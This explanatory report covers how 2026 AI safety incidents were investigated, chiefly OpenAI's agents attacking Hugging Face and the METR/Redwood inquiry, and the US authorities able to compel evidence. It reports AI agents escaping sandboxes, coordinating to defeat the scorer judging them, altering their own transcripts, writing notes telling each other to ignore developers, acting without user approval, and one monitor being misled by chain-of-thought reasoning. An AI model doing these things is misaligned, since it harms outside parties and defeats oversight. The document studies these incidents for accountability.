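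Meta investigates incidents internally. In March 2026, one of its in-house AI agents posted technical advice on a company forum without approval from the employee using it. A colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view. Futurism described the episode from an incident report and other company communications, and noted that Meta had given it a formal severity grade.

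| Review | What the reviewers searched | What they found | From earliest known event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 30 | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents in six runs | Three to four months |
| AISI, August 4 | 122 runs of one exercise | 19 actions in 10 runs | 10 days |
| Meta, early August | Not disclosed | One company hacked | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, September 9 | About 481 million transcripts | Four incidents in seven runs | About eight months |

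### Which incidents deserve a full inquiry?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a May 2026 survey of AI companies, catalogued 44 incidents. Four months later, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands, according to sources quoted in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). That total includes failed attempts and some cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The two figures measure different things, so the increase between them is not a trend.

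Nobody can investigate tens of thousands of incidents thoroughly. If 20,000 incidents each took one investigator a day, the work would occupy about 90 people for a year. Companies have to sort the incidents first, a process called triage, and they may never return to the cases they set aside.

AI systems now do much of the initial sorting. OpenAI used one to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor rated about 1,000 conversations moderately severe and referred them to human reviewers, though many came from deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level. The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported, according to AI News. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer.

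Ranking incidents by harm would miss some of the most important ones. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May hurt nobody, but a full inquiry then might have prevented the attack in July. An incident probably deserves a full inquiry if the company's own monitoring missed it, or if luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented serious harm. Minor misbehaviour that keeps happening after a fix also deserves a closer look, because the fix may have addressed the wrong cause.

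*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a formal process that OpenAI announced on September 16. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, and OpenAI then puts it on one of three tracks. It aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who think the company is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior leadership.

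Along with the process, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. Both the sorting and the appeal therefore take place within OpenAI.

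An outsider could check the sorting by examining a random sample of the dismissed cases. If none of 300 sampled cases were serious, serious cases would probably make up less than 1 per cent of all those dismissed. If 20,000 cases had been dismissed, up to 200 could still be serious.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI had a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the July attack. Under the plan, which is part of its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, response teams assess an incident's root cause, scope and impact and contain it, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But OpenAI applies the framework's risk processes to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, so they may not have covered a research model being tested.

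On August 18, OpenAI announced a slowdown in its AI training. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and that a larger training run for a future model was still on hold. TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown began or when it would end.

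OpenAI also made its incident response more centralised. It now monitors more of its models' activity and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The more centralised response addresses one failure of the summer, when different teams each knew part of what had happened. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

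Despite these measures, OpenAI had another problem a month later, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company has since run frontier training without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

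The new system can shorten only the delay after someone decides to act. It might have saved some of the five and a half hours OpenAI took on July 19, but it would not have helped in June, when on-call staff advised against stopping the test.

Better monitoring has limits too. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The monitor treated the environment as simulated because of what the model had written in its chain of thought. When researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

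Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should check that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved, then watch the runs as they happen. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that reads "You do not have internet access" may mistake a real website for part of the test.

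In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and includes guidelines on investigating misalignment incidents. If OpenAI applied the idea strictly, an unexplained incident would be a reason to delay training. But the company would both write the argument and decide whether it was good enough.

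A more concrete test is to recreate past incidents with the new safeguards in place, as OpenAI did before putting an earlier model back into internal use. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This kind of test shows whether a fix would have worked in those incidents, but agents may still find another route, as they did in July.

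Other companies' published commitments are often weaker. xAI says only that it "may" hold a postmortem after a catastrophe. Google DeepMind said in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An incident involving a less capable model might not trigger that commitment.

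### How far to trust a company's own account

Outside investigators could hardly have matched Anthropic's speed in July, and they might never have learned about the choice between two versions of Mythos 5. But Anthropic's first explanation, a misconfigured test, was also the more comfortable one, because a company can fix a test more easily than a model whose reasoning leads it to attack strangers. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited the early analysis, which is believable, and it did correct itself in public. Still, it found the missing transcripts only because it was preparing to show its records to METR.

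Selective disclosure is harder to detect when a report is long and detailed. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees'. Wijk and colleagues' report, published the same day, quotes the agents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is more favourable about Anthropic's August risk report, which includes many unflattering details, but only on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

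According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected the companies of publicising the incidents to advertise how powerful their models were. This is less plausible given that AISI, a government tester with nothing to sell, saw similar behaviour. In explaining the incidents, OpenAI's Chen told Axios that the company's models had improved faster than expected, but also that it could change some things internally.

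Lawyers can limit what a company writes down. In the United States, legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a court could still order a company to produce an agent's transcripts. But the analysis of those transcripts may be protected, and in AI incidents much of the value is in the analysis. An injured party who received 1,300 transcripts without it might have to repeat work that cost Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 in computing credits.

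Courts sometimes order companies to hand over incident reports prepared through their lawyers. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ruled in 2020 that the bank had to hand over a security firm's report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. Rulings like this can encourage lawyers to have less put in writing. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people across the cybersecurity industry for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often restricted who could see investigators' findings and sometimes told investigators not to write a final report.

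A company can run two inquiries, one for its lawyers and an ordinary one for its engineers. The retailer Target did so after a 2013 data breach, and a court largely upheld privilege for the lawyers' inquiry. An AI company could do the same and publish the engineers' findings. It would still have to let the engineers write statements that could hurt it in court, such as Anthropic's admission that it had been a mistake to leave the tasks that taught limits out of Mythos 5's training.

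## What can outside investigators do when the company sets the terms?

A company that reviews its own incident chooses what to search for and what to publish. On July 29, 2026, OpenAI gave up part of that control by agreeing to let three outside researchers examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. They had no legal power to demand anything, so they saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. They still changed the public account of the attack considerably, partly because they were free to tell readers how much evidence they lacked.

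### The seven questions

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, though the researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for records and waited for staff to collect them. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

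The agreement covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally, only testing them, or never planning to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
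6. Did separate agents collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in the framework METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question because many of the tasks were impossible, and the researchers answered yes. But it directed attention to a flaw in the test, and none of the questions covered the decisions of the people running the test.

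The agreement excluded the message boards of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned changes would help. It left out three subjects from METR's own framework: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers were not asked to confirm anything in OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen.

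OpenAI explained the dates by noting that agents first gained administrator control of the package server on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. That period includes the June 27 alert and the server repair in early July, when OpenAI might have prevented the attack by stopping its tests for longer. But the seven questions did not cover how OpenAI handled either event, and nearly every transcript the researchers read came from July 7 or later, so the only public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

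The cut-off also weakened some answers to the agreed questions. Many agents wanted to rewrite earlier parts of their own transcripts, and the researchers found none that had done so by July 13. But they could not rule out that agents succeeded the following week, after gaining control of more of OpenAI's systems. Transcripts from that week might have shown whether any did, but they were outside the agreed period.

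### What OpenAI could remove or change

The researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work broadly. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers what kind of information was missing. According to a statement at the front of the published report, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

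Several of the noted redactions concern technical details, such as how often the agents' computing environments reset. A more significant one covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. Those facts might help explain why the agents behaved as they did. The model was also unavailable for testing because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

Readers also have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important, and a fact that doesn't affect the answers to the seven agreed questions may matter a lot to someone else. Wijk and colleagues left out the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. Their findings about the agents' behaviour don't depend on those names, but the services' customers might have wanted to know them.

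OpenAI also limited how much the researchers could quote. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They paraphrased others and noted where they were unsure what an agent had meant. Agents often reason in clipped, ambiguous notes, so a paraphrase gives readers only the investigators' interpretation. The researchers left out one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. Other specialists could have tried to interpret it if they had seen the original words.

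Working on OpenAI's premises created a smaller problem. The researchers did much of their writing elsewhere, where they could not go back to the transcripts. After they had left, they added an episode about an agent that had promised to risk its own task to help the others, but they could not confirm whether it had kept its promise.

OpenAI also reviewed drafts of the researchers' report, sending four rounds of feedback, redactions or edits between August 2 and August 24. In response, the researchers corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Most investigators let the organisation they are examining check a draft for mistakes, and some of OpenAI's comments probably made the report more accurate. But the researchers could not review OpenAI's own technical report, which drew on their work. They first saw it when both reports came out on August 26, so they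 had no chance to point out disagreements before publication.

### What changed with fuller access

In July, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" in a statement quoted in *Stable systems have stable outputs*. The outside researchers found a different main motive. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It found that 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer they believed would check their work, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

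The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's July account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. It made the attack look like an extreme form of looking up the answers, whereas the fuller account describes hundreds of agents working together to defeat the process meant to judge them.

That account emerged only after three visits. After the first, Wijk and colleagues told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how the company had selected their transcripts and had received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day. On August 3, they proposed a much broader set of records, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limitations. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the broader set would take much more time.

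On the second visit, the researchers worked out what kinds of messages the agents had sent, but they remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. In their next draft, submitted on August 7, they warned that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to study a nearly complete set. With that set, they could for the first time count the agents involved, follow projects passed from one agent to another, and discover that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

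The warning in the August 7 draft seems to have been the researchers' most effective tool. If OpenAI had refused to provide more transcripts, two outside organisations would have reported publicly that most of the evidence was missing. When investigators can publish the limits of their access, the company has a reason to give them more, even if they can't compel it to.

METR did not always have this advantage. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to call the work an audit. If the July investigators had worked on those terms, OpenAI could have ended their investigation after two days with 285 transcripts, and nobody outside would have known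 what they had missed.

### Could anyone call it independent?

Some critics objected that three people and seven questions were far too few for an incident in which agents went on to take over much of OpenAI's research cluster. Others argued that a company should get no credit for an independent investigation if it can edit the report and refuse to let the same people in next time. In their view, OpenAI got good publicity from the outside scrutiny while avoiding the questions most likely to embarrass it.

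The day after the two reports appeared, the AI publication Transformer described everyone responsible for advanced AI as "completely unprepared", including governments, AI companies and safety researchers. Its article is excerpted in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. If so, better terms with OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem. A team of three may be the most an outside group can assemble in a week, and a larger one would have needed more people with the right skills who could drop their other work.

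Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI set limits, and they list the exclusions. They defend the arrangement, saying that OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they found gaps. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by their substantive claims.

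The admission shows that the report is less independent, though it also makes its authors more believable. It suggests that readers should be most careful about tone and emphasis, which a wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI can affect without anyone writing something false. The main facts are harder to soften, and several were plainly damaging to OpenAI. Publishing the changes OpenAI requested, with the researchers' response to each, would let outsiders judge how much the company's comments affected the report.

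Money seems a less likely source of influence. METR says it runs on donations, although AI companies also give it access and free use of their models. In August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. The $400,000 in credits from OpenAI is about 0.6 per cent of that, and the researchers spent them on analysing OpenAI's own data. METR could pay for the credits itself, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts.

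Access may be companies' main leverage over outside reviewers, but two recent cases suggest that companies don't always withdraw it from reviewers who criticise them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the argument's rigour and found that a staff survey behind it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic gave METR wider access later that year. OpenAI let one employee each from METR and Redwood spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents. In October, METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

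These cases are encouraging, but they concern companies that had already chosen to let reviewers in. They also can't show whether the reviewers held back any criticism before publication, or how a company would react to a finding that threatened a major product or a court case.

### Closer access at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, a closer arrangement than the one OpenAI had agreed to in July. The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

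Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose of independent evaluation as closing the gap between what a company and outside evaluators understand about the company's systems. Some relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic prefers to show it to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company they are assessing. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

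After an incident, an embedded team would already know where the company keeps its logs and whom to ask, and it could start before anyone wiped a machine. The three researchers at OpenAI spent much of their first two visits learning how the company had put their data together. But people who share an office with staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

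Anthropic has also been preparing for METR to examine Anthropic's own hacking incidents. METR's *Updates* list includes no report on those incidents through its November 5 entries. This is only weak evidence that no report exists, because the list also omits the OpenAI investigation.

### When the best evidence stays secret

METR published a statement on October 14 about how it assesses risks at AI companies. Under its approach to transparency, it keeps the right to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had to use that right three weeks after publishing the statement.

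METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Although no incident prompted the assessment, Anthropic had the same kind of power over the text as OpenAI had in August. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the confidential details could help rival developers speed up.

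METR had much more time at Anthropic than at OpenAI and saw far more, but it could publish a smaller share of what mattered. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days, and held around fifteen interviews. It had spent 18 working days at OpenAI's offices in the summer. METR again took no payment, but accepted free use of the company's models.

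METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 for models from every developer. Outside experts can debate which figure is the better guide, but they cannot check whether the secret evidence justifies METR's preference.

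Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. He praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress should see the full report. His inference is reasonable, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material, which publication would normally allow them to examine.

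METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and by describing other significant redactions in the text. Readers can therefore tell roughly where the gaps are, although METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The redactions also did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

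Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A safety assessment that described in detail how Anthropic trains its models could help competitors move faster, which would work against the assessment's purpose. Outside groups that hold such material also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

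The training method a company keeps confidential may have caused the incident. If a company had rewarded its AI agents for getting around obstacles and then redacted the description of that training, other developers could not learn to avoid the same mistake. A second group of reviewers, bound to secrecy but chosen by someone other than the company, could check whether the public conclusions follow from the unredacted report. They could also judge whether each redaction protected a trade secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

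### Six questions about independence

An investigation can be more or less independent, depending partly on who controls each stage. The middle column gives answers to six questions about that control for the METR and Redwood investigation of OpenAI, and the right-hand column shows a possible arrangement that would be more independent.

| Who does this? | At OpenAI in summer 2026 | A more independent arrangement |
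|---|---|---|
| Selects the investigators | OpenAI chose to admit METR and Redwood | An outside body appoints them |
| Funds the work | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | Public money, or a fund that all developers pay into |
| Sets the scope | OpenAI and METR agreed on it; OpenAI set the dates and added a question | The investigators, who can widen it as they learn more |
| Grants access | OpenAI, in response to requests | The investigators can require records, interviews and use of the model |
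| Edits the report | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions and comments | The investigators, with an outside referee for disputed redactions |
| Publishes | METR and Redwood, on the same day as OpenAI | The investigators, when they are ready |

Anthropic's October arrangement clearly improves access. It does less for selection and editing, since Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can require redactions. By the same test, an ordinary adviser has very little independence. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. Their work may well have improved the technical report, but OpenAI wrote and published it.

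The company's control of the scope probably does the most damage, because the other limits can leave traces. Investigators can mark a redaction, and the researchers at OpenAI used a random sample of messages to estimate how many transcripts they lacked. But if a question falls outside the agreement, the report will have no finding on it and may not mention it. METR and Redwood partly made up for this by listing the exclusions, so readers at least knew not to take the lack of findings on OpenAI's decisions in June as a sign that those decisions were sound.

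A company still has to accept better terms. If METR asked to investigate the hacking incident that Meta confirmed in August, and Meta refused, METR could publish the refusal, but it would have no transcripts to read.

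## Who in the United States has the power to investigate?

If an AI company refuses to admit outside researchers, several American authorities can force it to hand over evidence. The FBI can obtain a search warrant. Congress and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. After the Hugging Face incident, the broadest publicly known demands came from the states. But these bodies investigate for their own purposes, such as proving a crime, protecting consumers or writing a law. None has the job of finding out why an AI system caused harm and publishing the answer so that other developers can avoid a repeat.

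### Reporting and investigating

A company with a duty to report must tell an official that something has happened, but it still decides which facts to include, and it keeps the evidence. An official with the power to investigate can check the company's account. Investigating an AI incident could require five powers: to compel documents such as transcripts and training records, enter premises, order the company to preserve the model, question people under oath, and publish findings without the company's consent.

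The server takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5 shows how much can depend on whether an investigator can demand evidence or only receive reports. An honest report that week would have described an administrator-level break-in and a rebuilt server, but probably not the agents' message board, because the leaders handling the incident did not know about it. An investigator who demanded the old server's storage could have found the messages.

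Most of the new state AI laws, and most of the AI bills in Congress, create duties to report. The powers to investigate generally come from older laws on other subjects.

### The FBI and the Justice Department

The FBI would investigate if a crime were suspected, and it has the strongest powers of any American investigator. With a judge's warrant, agents can enter a company's offices and seize or copy its computers. Prosecutors can use a grand jury to demand documents and sworn testimony. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, so a company that deleted a model while the FBI was asking about it could be prosecuted.

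Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI before anyone knew whose AI agents were responsible. A criminal investigation suits that stage, when the attacker is unknown and may have acted on purpose, but it suits later stages less well. Federal hacking law generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Hugging Face's chief executive did not believe anyone at OpenAI had meant harm. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and if they decide that no person committed a crime, they normally close the case without publishing what they learned. Secrecy rules also cover much of what a grand jury hears. Employees who fear prosecution can refuse to answer questions, which makes every other inquiry harder.

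State prosecutors can open criminal investigations too. Florida's attorney general announced one in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, concerning a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The state demanded a list of all employees working on ChatGPT and OpenAI's organisation charts for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting. With dated charts, investigators can work out who was responsible for a decision when the company made it, which they cannot learn from a chat transcript.

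### CISA and the Commerce Department

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps organisations defend against and recover from cyberattacks. Under a 2022 law, it writes rules that require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it can subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. That law does not obviously cover an AI developer testing a research model, and it gives CISA no right to enter the developer's offices.

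CISA therefore depends largely on companies' cooperation. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety and risks of its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He would have had less reason to ask if the agencies could have demanded the information themselves. The government had a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents, but dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation.

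The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has technical staff who could interpret an agent's transcripts. But it tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel a developer to provide anything. Commerce has stronger powers to enforce export controls, including subpoenas and inspections, but an accident in a company's own test is not in itself an export violation. In 2024 the department proposed requiring regular reports from developers of advanced models. The Trump administration revoked the order behind that proposal in January 2025.

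The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of a voluntary AI security framework but did not publish the details (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). More than two dozen advocates asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Until the terms are public, outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the companies have agreed to do after an incident.

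### The Federal Trade Commission and industry regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, for example by promising security they do not provide. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It can also order companies to file special reports for a study without accusing them of anything, and then publish its findings, leaving out trade secrets. These studies come closer to a safety investigation than anything else a federal agency can currently do to an AI developer, but they can take years.

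In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes reports from the end of September that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry into several companies could compare their evidence directly. For instance, it could examine Irregular's faulty test environment using evidence from both Anthropic and Meta. But the FTC usually investigates in private, and it looks for violations of law. It might have little to pursue if a test went wrong without misleading or injuring any consumer.

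Regulators of particular industries have more routine access. The Food and Drug Administration can inspect factories that make medical devices, bank examiners can read a bank's internal records, and the highway safety agency can demand crash data and order recalls. These agencies get involved when a product or business they regulate fails. Hugging Face hosts software, and OpenAI had not released the research model, so no industry regulator was clearly responsible. If one model caused failures in hospitals, banks and power companies at once, each regulator would investigate the failures in its own industry, and perhaps none could demand the developer's training records.

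The Securities and Exchange Commission might have authority to investigate a developer that sells shares to the public. OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A takeover of much of a company's research cluster by AI agents might well qualify, but investors need to know the financial consequences, and a safety investigator would ask about much more than those.

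### Congress

On July 31, ten days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, more than 40 organisations asked Congress to investigate immediately. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), argues that the incident resulted from OpenAI's own decisions, because the company had designed the test, set the agents' goals and controlled the safeguards. It asks Congress to examine whether developing and testing advanced AI needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight.

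Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in September as chair of the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. His letter to OpenAI asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and requested documents about the incident and about the company's policies more broadly (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the letter asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood had left out those subjects. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the outside researchers had seen too little of what led to the attack and what followed it.

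OpenAI responded to both senators by pointing to its own investigation and its published report, which Hawley considered incomplete. The company could choose how fully to answer because a senator's letter, unlike a committee subpoena, has no legal force. Committees can also question witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and publish whatever they find. Congress has long maintained that it need not accept attorney-client privilege, so a committee might obtain analysis that a court would let a company withhold. But committees have few staff who could interpret the evidence, and they cannot search a building or run a model themselves.

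METR supplied some of the missing expertise. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on September 30 about the Hugging Face incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate future incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, was due to speak at a closed briefing for lawmakers earlier that month. Both could explain the published findings, but OpenAI's right to redact presumably limited what else they could say.

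Hawley also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" and cited researchers' warnings about human extinction. Lawmakers have good reason to raise both subjects. But an inquiry that covers both as well as the incident may explain the incident badly, because the engineers who know why the June test continued would be answering questions in the middle of a much larger argument.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs, so Hawley will no longer chair the subcommittee. The new chair can continue the inquiry, drop it or replace the letter with a subpoena. House Democrats had been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, led by Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and the House Democratic leader was reportedly open to it. LaCasse notes that Democrats on committees that already oversee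 AI may be reluctant to support it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects both hearings and subpoenas.

A congressional subpoena, unlike a bill, does not need President Trump's signature. But if a company defied one, Congress would have to either ask the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt or bring a slower civil case itself. Most companies negotiate before either happens, and an AI developer seeking investors and government customers would probably do the same.

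### State attorneys general

The states moved faster than the federal government. On August 3, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety*. They told the company to preserve its records or risk court penalties. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

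OpenAI was testing the model internally, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes it as "released". An investigator needs to get this distinction right because some legal duties apply only to products on the market.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on August 20, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it four days later. The 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover everyone involved in the incident, all records of how OpenAI discovered it, every safety measure used in the test, all materials about the unreleased model, and any other occasion on which an OpenAI agent broke into a computer system. The on-call advice of June 27 and the research model's training seem to fall within these requests.

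The subpoena also forbids OpenAI to destroy relevant records. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when and why. A full answer could show who deleted the items that disappeared on July 19, and what evidence OpenAI lost when it wiped the compromised machines.

Alabama might find the evidence hard to use. The instructions call for page images with accompanying text, with at most 1,000 images in a folder. At 500 words a page, the 1.95 billion words of transcripts in the earlier illustration would fill 3.9 million pages in 3,900 folders. Like the researchers at OpenAI, a state consumer office would need AI systems to read them, and it would also need people able to check the results.

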